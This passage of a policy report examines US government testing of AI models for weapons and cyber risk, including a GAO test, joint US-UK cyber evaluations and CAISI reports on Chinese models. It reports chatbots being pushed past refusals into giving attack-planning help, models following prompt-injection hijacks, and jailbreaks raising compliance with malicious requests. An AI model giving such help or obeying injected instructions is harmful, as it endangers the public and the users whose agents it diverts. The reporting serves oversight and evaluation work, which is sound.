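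Neither benchmark can measure uplift, the difference a model makes to what a person can achieve. Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model with people who have only ordinary sources such as the internet. OpenAI ran an experiment like this in early 2024 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Some had only the internet, and others also had GPT-4. They all did written tasks related to creating a biological threat, and graders scored their answers out of ten for accuracy. Access to GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students, increases too small to be statistically significant in a group that size.

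GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the results can't be assumed to hold for current models, but the experiment still illustrates two difficulties with this kind of testing. With 50 people at each skill level, researchers can easily miss a real but moderate effect. And the participants only wrote plans, while an attacker would also have to obtain materials and do delicate manual work.

One way to close that gap is to have volunteers do the laboratory work, but making a real weapon would be a crime, and the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention ban developing such weapons. Researchers can instead use harmless substitutes, for example by asking beginners to grow a safe microbe with similar techniques. They then have to judge how well success with the substitute predicts success with something dangerous, and the evidence for that judgment may be secret. The taskforce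 could add the most here, because companies can recruit beginners and rent a laboratory but cannot easily compare the results with what the government knows about real weapons programs.

### The Government Accountability Office's test of four chatbots

In 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates and audits for Congress and is not a member of the taskforce, published a test without a comparison group. The scenarios were an attack with explosives and an attack on the electrical grid, so the test is not evidence about nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But it is a rare public government test of how well safeguards hold against people trying to get past them.

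According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 November 2026, investigators prompted ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without the developers' knowledge. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reported that the investigators chose the four using surveys and web traffic data, and assigned two at random to each scenario. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had requested the test.

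All four chatbots supplied information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. The investigators encountered refusals, deletions and account suspensions, but got around them with techniques that GAO called common. GAO did not publish the prompts, the techniques or which chatbot gave which answers.

The investigators then checked the plans through research, surveillance of locations and interviews with experts. They did not try out every instruction, and they changed some checks for safety. GAO judged the plans "largely viable", though some of the output was wrong. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* described inaccurate maps, physical barriers the chatbots had overlooked, and a proposed date when no event was taking place.

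One success per product is enough to show that people can defeat these safeguards, but a handful of trials cannot show how often they would succeed or which company's product is safest. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons among platforms.

Anthropic's more important objection was that GAO had no baseline group planning the same attacks with ordinary sources and so could not measure uplift, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. This is hard to reconcile with its summary, in which GAO said that the information was not new but that the chatbots had turned it into viable plans within hours, "rather than weeks or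 months". That is a claim about uplift, but the investigators had not timed anyone working without a chatbot.

OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had added. MeriTalk confirmed that the investigators had put the plans together from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. GAO pointed to its description of the method and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information usable in an attack. OpenAI and GAO could both be right. Trained investigators are better than most people at spotting which answers matter and filling the gaps, so a beginner with the same chatbot might have produced a much worse plan.

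The companies' replies also show why a high refusal rate offers little reassurance. Kevin Walsh of GAO said one company had reviewed more than 300 of the investigators' prompts and found that its chatbot answered about a third harmlessly, refused another third and steered the rest toward something safer. Walsh said the investigators got what they wanted anyway. A company that grades answers one at a time may also overlook the risk they pose together.

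All four companies said they had improved their products since the test. OpenAI reviewed 325 responses and ran the requests behind them through a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more and gave safer alternatives. IBTimes UK noted that GAO had not verified this. Rerunning old requests is also a lenient test, because a person who is refused will change the question. SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, said GAO had used paid American accounts, which it considers less risky than free or foreign ones. If its safeguards vary by account type, results from one type may not apply to the others.

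For nuclear and biological risks, the GAO test is mainly a reason not to rely on safeguards alone. Companies may protect those subjects more heavily, as Anthropic did with its nuclear classifier, and an attacker would also need materials and skills that no chatbot can supply. But if a model did contain dangerous information about weapons, the test results would cast doubt on whether ordinary refusals could keep users from getting it.

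GAO made no recommendations because it had reviewed private products rather than a government program. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, promised that one of its first hearings would be about AI safety and said she would look into requiring more rigorous testing.

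## Testing for cyberattack and infrastructure risks

The public can see more of the government's testing in cybersecurity than in any other subject. A computer can check whether a model has broken into another computer, so no expert has to grade the answers, and many practice targets are public. The center could therefore run cyber tests without a classified environment, and it published scores for several models between November 2024 and July 2026.

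### How testers score a break-in

Most of these tests copy a competition called capture the flag. The organizers hide a "flag", usually a random string of characters, in a computer or program with a deliberate weakness. Contestants can reach the flag only by exploiting the weakness, and they solve the challenge by submitting the correct string.

A chatbot can't enter such a contest by itself, so the testers' software sends the model a description of the task and a list of tools, such as a command line. The model replies with a command, and the software runs it on an isolated virtual computer and sends back the output. The model then chooses its next command. This continues until the model submits the flag or reaches its step limit.

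For its first public cyber tests, the center used Cybench, a set of 40 challenges that Stanford University researchers had collected from four professional-level competitions. Some involve breaking weak encryption, and others involve attacking a website or working out what a program does from its compiled code. The fastest human team's time on each challenge ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. The center gave each model ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. This rule is suitable for measuring risk because a real attacker can also keep trying and will know when an attempt has worked, but it doesn't account for the alarms that failed attempts might set off.

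### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The center, then the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), ran its first published cyber tests jointly with the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). They tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests, and together they gave each developer their findings before the model's release.

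UK AISI had 47 challenges, 15 of them from a public competition. Experts wrote the other 32 privately, so a model is less likely to have seen their answers in training. Reviewers rated the difficulty on a scale that runs from a technical non-expert to a well-resourced nation state. An "apprentice" on this scale has one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity.

The table gives the main scores from two reports by US AISI and UK AISI, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The "best rival" is the highest-scoring comparison model on each test. The comparison models in November were the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and GPT-4o, and the upgraded Claude was added in December.

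| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best rival, November | o1 | Best rival, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level cyber challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model, where 100% is the best human improvement (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

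US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave o1's apprentice-level score as 46 percent in the summary of their technical report but 36 percent in the results. The table uses 36 percent, which also appears in the shorter public account.

None of the five models in the December test solved any of the 16 Cybench challenges that had taken the fastest human team longer than 75 minutes. Most of the British challenges were at the two easiest levels, and only two needed an expert.

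These scores are best read as minimums. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so the testers adapted their software to help it recover from errors. In the technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) expected users to find more ways to improve the model's performance. They also warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model was safe to release.

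The institutes also tested Claude's safeguards, and publicly available jailbreaks got past them in most cases. Claude scored below human experts on most sets of multiple-choice biology questions, but it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools for analyzing the sequences.

The Claude test took place about a month before NIST founded the taskforce and is not on record as the taskforce's work. The institutes named no other agency as a participant. For o1, US AISI said the NSA and CISA helped with the cyber tests, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. All of them belonged to the taskforce, which was four weeks old when the results came out on 18 December.

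The NSA and CISA experts read transcripts of the models' attempts and gave opinions on how hard and realistic the challenges were, and on what the models' strengths and weaknesses would mean in real operations. This is the closest thing in the public record to a taskforce evaluation of a named model. But US AISI did not mention the taskforce in its account, and the technical report has no section on what the experts concluded. Software marked the Cybench challenges, so the experts did not affect the scores.

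### Whether o1's lead was luck

On Cybench, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges (45 percent), while the next-best models, the upgraded Claude and o1-preview, solved 14 each.

The 40 challenges are a sample of the similar challenges that someone could have written, and a different 40 would have produced different scores. The standard error measures how much a score typically shifts from sample to sample. For a model that solves a share p of N challenges, it is √(p(1 − p)/(N − 1)). For o1 this is √(0.45 × 0.55/39) = 0.080, or 8.0 percentage points, which matches the technical report.

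The margin of error at 95 percent confidence is about twice the standard error, so o1's score is 45 percent, give or take 16 points. The other two models each scored 35 percent with a standard error of 7.6 points, so their margin is about 15 points and the ranges overlap heavily.

If o1 and a rival model had been tested on separate sets of 40 challenges each, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be √(8.0² + 7.6²), or about 11 points. The gap was 10 points. Two equally good models would end up at least that far apart more than a third of the time.

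But the models took the same 40 challenges, so an easy set would have helped them all, and their results can be compared more precisely. o1 solved every challenge that its rivals solved, and four more than either of the tied rivals. If o1 and one of those rivals were equally good, each of the four would be a coin toss, and one model or the other would win all four one time in eight. This is better evidence of a difference than the overlapping ranges suggest, but it falls short of the one-in-twenty standard that researchers commonly use.

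o1 solved three individual challenges that no rival solved, all involving encryption. It solved one on all ten attempts, another on three and the last on only one. The single success could easily be luck, but the ten out of ten almost certainly isn't, since four rivals failed that challenge in a combined 40 attempts. The institutes concluded that o1 was roughly level with its rivals except on cryptography, and these results support that conclusion.

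A model's score can also change between tests when the model hasn't changed. The upgraded Claude scored 32.5 percent on Cybench in November and 35 percent in December, a shift as large as the November gap between it and its best rival. On the British apprentice-level challenges, its score rose from 36 to 46 percent. The testers may have adjusted their software between tests. The apprentice level also has only about 13 challenges, so solving one more raises the score by almost 8 points.

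Larger tests reduce this noise, but halving the standard error takes four times as many challenges. Small gaps between leading models are still hard to interpret. In 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6 percent on UK AISI's hardest cyber tasks, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

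### DeepSeek and the criticism of the test

In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump directed the center, now called CAISI, to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. CAISI kept testing American models too. OpenAI wrote that the center had evaluated its models' cyber and other security-related capabilities for more than a year. But the center's public reports now focused on Chinese models. Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, so CAISI could test the models without their cooperation.

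The first report, published on 30 September 2025, covered three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. It ran the DeepSeek weights itself rather than using the company's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results therefore don't reflect any filters DeepSeek adds to its app.

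The next table shows cyber results for DeepSeek's best model at the time and for the Chinese models in CAISI's later reports. The tests differ, so only scores on the same test are comparable.

| Chinese model | Report | Test | Score | Best US score given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | Cybench | 40.0% | 73.5% (GPT-5) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | CVE-Bench | 36.7% | 66.7% (Opus 4) |
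| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Cybench | 40.0% | 73.5% (GPT-5) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | CVE-Bench | 50.5% | 66.7% (Opus 4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (partly estimated) | 71% (GPT-5.5) |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3% | 70.5% (GPT-5.5) |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | ExploitBench | 21.4% | 57.2% (Mythos Preview) |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | "The Last Ones" network | 17 of 32 steps | 28.5 steps (average of the leading models) |

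GPT-5 scored 33.5 points higher than DeepSeek V3.1 on Cybench. If the set still had about 40 challenges, the gap was roughly three times its standard error, even by the cruder method that treats the two scores as if they came from separate tests. Unlike o1's lead, this one is very unlikely to be due to chance.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions (a prompt injection) divert an agent from its user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running on the leading American models. The ratio alone doesn't show how often this happened, and the rate could still be small. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

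In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford called CAISI's report on DeepSeek a political hit piece. Hartford has a stake in the argument because he makes models that don't refuse requests, but some of his objections are serious. He objected that CAISI used private benchmarks that nobody else could check and left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral. He thought DeepSeek's weak refusals reflected less spending on safety training. He also accused CAISI of conflating the risk of sending data to DeepSeek's servers with the much smaller risk of running its weights locally, and pointed out that CAISI had found no backdoors or spyware in the weights.

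His complaint about secret tests does little to weaken the cyber finding, because Cybench is public and shows a wide gap. He was wrong to suggest that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open model, since it tested gpt-oss, which has open weights and scored 49.5 percent on Cybench, higher than every DeepSeek model. But CAISI's summary combines the American models into one jailbreak figure, so it does not show whether DeepSeek was unusually easy to jailbreak for an open model.

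Hartford's criticism of the framing was stronger. In CAISI's announcement, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called the test one of "American vs. adversary AI", a phrase repeated in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). Readers who distrust that language can still use the hijacking result, which matters to any company that lets one of these models read its email.

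The taskforce's role in the DeepSeek evaluation is unclear. CAISI built some of its private benchmarks with universities and "other federal agencies", but it did not name the agencies, say which benchmarks they worked on or mention the taskforce.

In December 2025, CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, again without naming another agency. Kimi scored 50.5 percent on CVE-Bench, in which models try to exploit known flaws in software, compared with 42.2 percent for gpt-oss. On Cybench, Kimi scored 40.0 percent and gpt-oss scored 49.5 percent, so ranking the models on either test alone would be misleading.

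### Measuring the gap in months

By 2026 CAISI was using a much larger set of capture-the-flag challenges. Its CTF-Archive-Diamond benchmark has 285 of them from an Arizona State University training platform, and the standard error on a typical score is about 3 points rather than 8. But the platform is public, so models may have seen some of the challenges or their solutions in training.

CAISI also began using item response theory, a method from school testing, to combine its benchmarks into one estimate of each model's ability. The method assigns each model an ability level and each task a difficulty level, based on what best fits all the results. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the difference between the two levels. A 400-point lead on CAISI's scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

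CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and scored it at 800 points, compared with 1,260 for GPT-5.5. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's (10^(460/400)), so it should solve about 14 out of 15 tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about equal to GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own benchmark results showed the model performing as well as two-month-old American models. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that the company acknowledged in its technical paper that it trailed the frontier by three to six months. The article also cites other estimates of about seven months. CAISI's figure is therefore at the high end of these estimates but not an outlier.

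CAISI took some steps that address the suspicion of bias. It said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than picking them for their results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported a result in DeepSeek's favor in 2026, when it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025 CAISI had listed cost among the company's shortcomings because GPT-5 mini did equivalent work for 35 percent less, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

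The cyber evidence in this evaluation is weaker than the headline result. CAISI estimated the 32 percent score on CTF-Archive-Diamond from a subset of the challenges, using the same statistical method to fill in the rest. Cyber also counted for only a fifth of the overall estimate, so the eight-month gap does not measure how far DeepSeek trails in hacking.

The two gaps can differ, as they did for GLM-5.2, a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched an American model from six months earlier in general ability and one from only four months earlier in cyber ability. CAISI published the assessment itself in July, although administration officials had reportedly told it in June to halt such publications. It did not mention the taskforce in this report or in its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

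### Exploits and simulated networks

When testing GLM-5.2, CAISI added ExploitBench, a test closer to professional work than capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles with a known solution. Carnegie Mellon University researchers developed it using 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must turn that flaw into the most powerful attack it can. It scores points for progress, from causing a crash to running arbitrary code on the target.

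CAISI measured the American models' capability on versions with the developers' outer layer of safeguards switched off, and tested safeguards on the public versions. Whether GLM-5.2 refused a request depended heavily on the wording. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to test refusals, because nothing in them sounded criminal. Since anyone who runs the weights can remove the refusals, CAISI treated its results as a minimum for what a determined user could get.

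GLM-5.2 also resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's 2025 models. None of 31 public attacks succeeded against it, although automated attacks that adapted to the model succeeded sooner against it than against the closed American models. This supports Hartford's view that the earlier weakness came from how much effort DeepSeek put into safety training and was not common to Chinese models.

Later that month CAISI and its British partner, by then called the UK AI Security Institute, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published the results on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot planned to release the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 did not run its own code on the target in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average.

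The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two best American models had finished it in six and seven of ten attempts.

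One success in ten attempts shows that Kimi K3 can complete the simulated attack, but it doesn't establish a 10 percent chance of success, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. They noted that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, and that its designers had built in a path to the end. Real networks may not have such a path.

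This was a joint project of the American and British institutes. They named no other US agency and did not mention the taskforce.

### What a classified test could add

The developers of these tests relied on public information or on what outside experts could invent, which limited how difficult the tests could be. In 2024, UK AISI had no challenges at the top two levels of its difficulty scale, which represent the skills of nation states, because governments put so much skill and money into such attacks that automated tests of them are hard to prepare. The NSA employs people who work at that level.

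The government may know of software flaws that the maker has not discovered, and these could serve as better test targets. No model can have read about such a flaw in training, so finding one would be real evidence of ability. As with nuclear questions, the agency would have to run the test on a copy of the model in a classified environment.

Knowledge of adversaries could matter even more. Suppose the NSA knows that a foreign hacking group breaks into networks easily but then explores them slowly, over months, to avoid detection. A model that writes excellent exploits would help that group little, but one that could explore stealthily might save it most of those months. None of the public tests described here rewards stealth. A classified test could reproduce the defenses the group faces and score models on the step where the group gets stuck.

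Such a test could also compare a model with the agency's own operators, who would be a better comparison than teams in a competition. As with the nuclear tests, outsiders could not check the results. Running the same models through a public benchmark would help a little, since officials could investigate any large disagreement between the two. Executive Order 14409 has since assigned the NSA to build a classified cyber benchmark.

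### Power and water systems

Attacks on critical infrastructure are harder to simulate than attacks on office networks, because the harm occurs in physical systems such as pipes and power lines. In December 2015, hackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity distributors, opened circuit breakers remotely and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Crews restored it within hours by operating equipment by hand, so the extent of the damage depended on them as much as on the hackers' skill.

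To measure this kind of risk, testers would have to simulate four things:

- the office network, and whatever separates it from the network that runs the plant;
- the controllers, which are small industrial computers that open valves and breakers, and the often decades-old protocols by which they communicate;
- the physical process, such as the pressure in a water main or the load on a transformer, and how it responds over minutes or hours;
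- the automatic protection and the human operators who might stop the attack.

A model that reached the controls of a simulated water plant would pass an ordinary capture-the-flag test, but it might still do no harm if a safety device kept the valve from opening too far, or if an operator noticed a strange reading and switched to manual control. A useful score would be how many customers lost water and for how long. Testers would also need several kinds of plant, because utilities use different equipment and a result for one may not apply to another.

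CISA could supply much of what such a simulation needs. It publishes warnings about flaws in industrial equipment, helps utilities after attacks and knows which products they use. In February 2024 it also warned, with the NSA and the FBI, that Chinese government hackers had gained lasting access to the networks of American infrastructure operators, apparently to be ready to disrupt that infrastructure in a crisis. The hackers relied on administrative tools already on the machines, which made their activity hard to distinguish from legitimate use. A test that used only software exploits would miss this method.

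The Energy Department's laboratories could check the simulation against real equipment. Idaho National Laboratory, one of the ten in the taskforce, has its own power grid for experiments. In a 2007 test there, researchers wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands to its circuit breakers, showing that a cyberattack could do lasting physical damage. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory also does research on the electricity grid.

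Most of the public evidence about AI models and control systems is British. In 2024 UK AISI listed knowledge of critical national infrastructure among nine cyber skills worth assessing, but did not test o1 on it. It later built "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Digital Today reported that no model had completed it when UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026.

That result may not last long. In the same round of tests, GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" twice in ten attempts, and by July the best American models were finishing it six or seven times. A failure on "Cooling Tower" also doesn't by itself show whether the industrial controls stopped the model or it never got past the ordinary computers before them.

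Neither the taskforce nor the center has published a test of a model against power or water controls, and no public document shows that CISA or the Energy laboratories have run one for the taskforce. The GAO's electrical grid scenario tested whether chatbots would help a person plan an attack, not whether a model could operate the controls. The closest American evidence is Kimi K3's one complete run through "The Last Ones". Many small water utilities probably have office networks as weakly defended as the one in that test, so the run bears on how an attack on a utility might begin. It did not include the pumps, valves or operators that determine whether customers lose water.

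## The move into CAISI and the May 2026 agreements with developers

On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. In the Commerce Department statement he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, but the center's daily work changed little. It stayed inside NIST, kept working with AI companies on a voluntary basis and continued to test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also kept the taskforce, though Lutnick did not mention it.

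### The new mandate

Lutnick told the center to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, devoted a section to evaluating the national-security risks of frontier models. The plan called on the center to run these evaluations in partnership with the developers, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and in coordination with agencies that specialize in cyber and weapons risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group.

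Lutnick's list of examples is shorter than Biden's. In NSM-25, Biden had also asked the center to test "system autonomy". Lutnick may have chosen the word "demonstrable" to exclude such concerns, which are harder to demonstrate than a computer break-in. But he wrote "such as", so the center could still test for autonomy. He did not list nuclear weapons either, which fits the earlier decision to leave them to the Energy Department.

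The word "unclassified" in the mandate is important for the taskforce. As long as the center led only unclassified tests, it depended on other agencies for anything classified and needed a regular way to hear from them.

### The taskforce after the change

For eleven months, public documents contain little evidence that the taskforce was still meeting. Lutnick named most of the taskforce's departments among the agencies that the center should work with, but he added the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the intelligence community and left out the National Institutes of Health. In its December 2025 recruitment notice, NIST claimed close partnerships across the government and said that the action plan had given the center seventeen tasks, including some on coordination among agencies, but it did not name the taskforce.

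NIST updated its original notice about the taskforce on 4 May 2026. It left the 2024 text unchanged, so the page still describes the AI Safety Institute as the chair and quotes Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. NIST added one short paragraph saying that the taskforce "has continued to expand" under CAISI and has participants from more than ten agencies. CAISI announced its new company agreements the next day, so NIST probably wrote the update to go with them.

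How much the taskforce grew depends on what NIST counts as an agency. The original members came from five departments (Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services). If "more than ten" refers to departments and independent agencies, at least six have joined. NIST also named several offices within those departments, such as the NSA and CISA. If each of these counts separately, along with the center, the taskforce started with seven members and has added at least four. NIST probably did not count the ten national laboratories as agencies, because the taskforce would then have started with more than ten members, and NIST offered the number as evidence of expansion.

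NIST has not published the names of the newcomers. Another intelligence agency is a reasonable guess, because Lutnick and the recruitment notice both mention the intelligence community, and the NSA was that community's only obvious representative on the taskforce in 2024. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, is a weaker candidate. It began working with the center in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*), but that partnership does not make it a member of the taskforce.

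NIST's description of the work also changed. In 2024 it promised that members would develop tests together and conduct joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. On 5 May 2026, it wrote that evaluators from across government "may participate" in evaluations and regularly provide feedback through the taskforce. This is a more modest description, since commenting on another team's results takes a few hours and joint red-teaming can occupy specialists for weeks. But it is better evidence of what the taskforce does, because it describes a practice rather than plans. Members may also have conducted the joint exercises without announcing them.

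### What the companies agreed to

The center's first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024. NIST called them memorandums of understanding and said they gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the developer of Grok. It also said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the action plan. MeriTalk identified the earlier partners as OpenAI and Anthropic.

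Nobody has published the agreements themselves, so what follows comes from NIST's summary, which is only a few paragraphs long.

The center can test models before and after release. The later tests matter partly because companies add tools to released models and sell them in new products.

Developers often give the government versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. These versions would be the most dangerous if stolen or leaked, so a company that supplies one is trusting the government's computer security as well as its discretion.

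The agreements "support testing in classified environments", according to NIST, which did not say this when it announced the 2024 agreements. This seems at odds with Lutnick's instruction that the center should lead unclassified evaluations. The center may make the arrangements while a cleared agency, such as the NSA or the Energy Department, runs the classified tests. That would help the smaller members of the taskforce, because they could get access through the center without separate agreements with developers. In 2024 the NNSA needed its own arrangement with Anthropic to red-team Claude in a top secret environment. Alternatively, the center may have begun to do classified testing itself. NIST did not say which, or whether the provision covers all five companies or only the three new ones.

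The government has been adding the kind of computers such tests require. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the NNSA has launched its first enterprise cloud approved for secret and restricted data. The NNSA says several projects use it but has not published usage figures. No document connects the cloud to the company agreements.

Another approach would leave the model with its developer. Edwards reported that in March 2026 the center began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping the data confidential. If such methods work well enough, a company might run a test without seeing the questions, and the government might get the results without holding the weights. Nuclear questions would be the hardest case, since the Energy Department would have to trust the method with restricted data. The center has not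 said it intends to use the methods this way.

The taskforce is involved through the last provision, which covers evaluators from other agencies. NIST did not say whether the companies can refuse particular agencies. A company might welcome a biologist from the National Institutes of Health but be much warier of the NSA.

### How far the agreements reach

NIST did not mention Meta, so the claim in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that every major American frontier developer was now taking part is true only if Meta is left out. The agreements are voluntary, and NIST's summary contains no penalty for a company that submits a model late or not at all.

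Anthropic's agreement survived a serious dispute between the company and the rest of the government. In February, Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". Two lawsuits were still unresolved when the center announced that it had renegotiated the earlier agreements. The Commerce Department appears to have decided that testing a model did not count as using it. The Pentagon's AI office and the NSA belong to the taskforce, so Defense Department officials may have been commenting on evaluations of Claude while their department was trying to stop using it.

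NIST said the agreements were meant to support information sharing, help companies make voluntary improvements, and give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and "the state of international AI competition". A test showing that a model can write a working exploit is a warning to the developer, and officials can also use the result to judge how far American companies are ahead of Chinese ones. These two uses can conflict, because an official who mainly wants to know which country is ahead has little reason to fund a slow study of whether safeguards hold.

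Microsoft put more weight on risk. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* said the work would include testing its frontier models, assessing safeguards and reducing "national security and large-scale public safety risks". Microsoft also announced an agreement with the UK AI Security Institute at the same time, so some of this language may reflect British priorities. NIST had used the phrase "public safety" repeatedly in its 2024 notice about the taskforce, but not in its May 2026 announcement.

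### One model's path through the system

Suppose Google DeepMind has finished training a new Gemini model and plans to release it in two months. The table follows the model through the process, as far as public documents describe it.

| Step | Status | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Google offers the model to the center | Documented | The agreement covers unreleased models and is voluntary. How early Google should offer a model, and whether it may leave one out, is unknown. |
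| Google supplies a version with weaker safeguards | Documented as common practice | NIST said developers "frequently" do this, without saying which ones or which safeguards they remove. |
| The center tests the model | Documented | NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations. It did not describe a standard set of tests. |
| A copy goes into a classified environment | Unknown | The agreements allow it. No document says that it has happened under them. |
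| Testers from other agencies take part | Unknown | NIST said that they may. The last model with named participants was o1, in December 2024. |
| Agencies give feedback through the taskforce | Documented as regular practice | The content of the feedback is unknown, and so is who receives it. |
| The center reports its findings to Google | Documented for earlier models | The center gave Anthropic and OpenAI findings before release in 2024. |
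| Google changes the model or delays the release | Unknown | NIST spoke of "voluntary product improvements". Google decides. |
| The center tests the model again after release | Documented as an option | How often it does so is unknown. |

The step that involves the taskforce is among the vaguest. NIST's sentence about feedback could mean that members comment on the center's methods, for instance by telling it that a biology test is too easy. It could also mean that they interpret results, as the NSA and CISA experts did when they read o1's transcripts, or that they advise the developer on a particular model. Feedback on methods would help with the next model, while an interpretation or advice might change the current one if it arrives before the release date.

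Feedback from a classified test could contain only what secrecy rules allow. The NNSA's list of indicators for Anthropic shows that such feedback can still be useful. But the work that led to the list took about a year, and a company preparing a release will rarely wait that long.

The best public evidence that findings lead to changes comes from before the 2026 agreements. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. An attacker who combined them with a hijacking attack could have taken control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. This is the company's own account of a successful collaboration. Flaws in ordinary software are also easier to fix than a model's knowledge of chemistry, because removing what a model has learned without damaging its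 other abilities is still a difficult research problem.

### More than 40 evaluations

NIST said in May 2026 that the center had completed "more than 40 such evaluations". "Such" refers to the evaluations before release, assessments after release and "other research" under the agreements that NIST listed in the previous sentence, so the figure is not a count of pre-deployment evaluations alone. It is probably not a count of models either, since the center could test one model before its release and again afterwards.

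The count might leave out the center's tests of Chinese models. DeepSeek and Moonshot had no agreement with the center, so a strict reading of NIST's sentence would exclude tests of their models, though NIST may well have included them.

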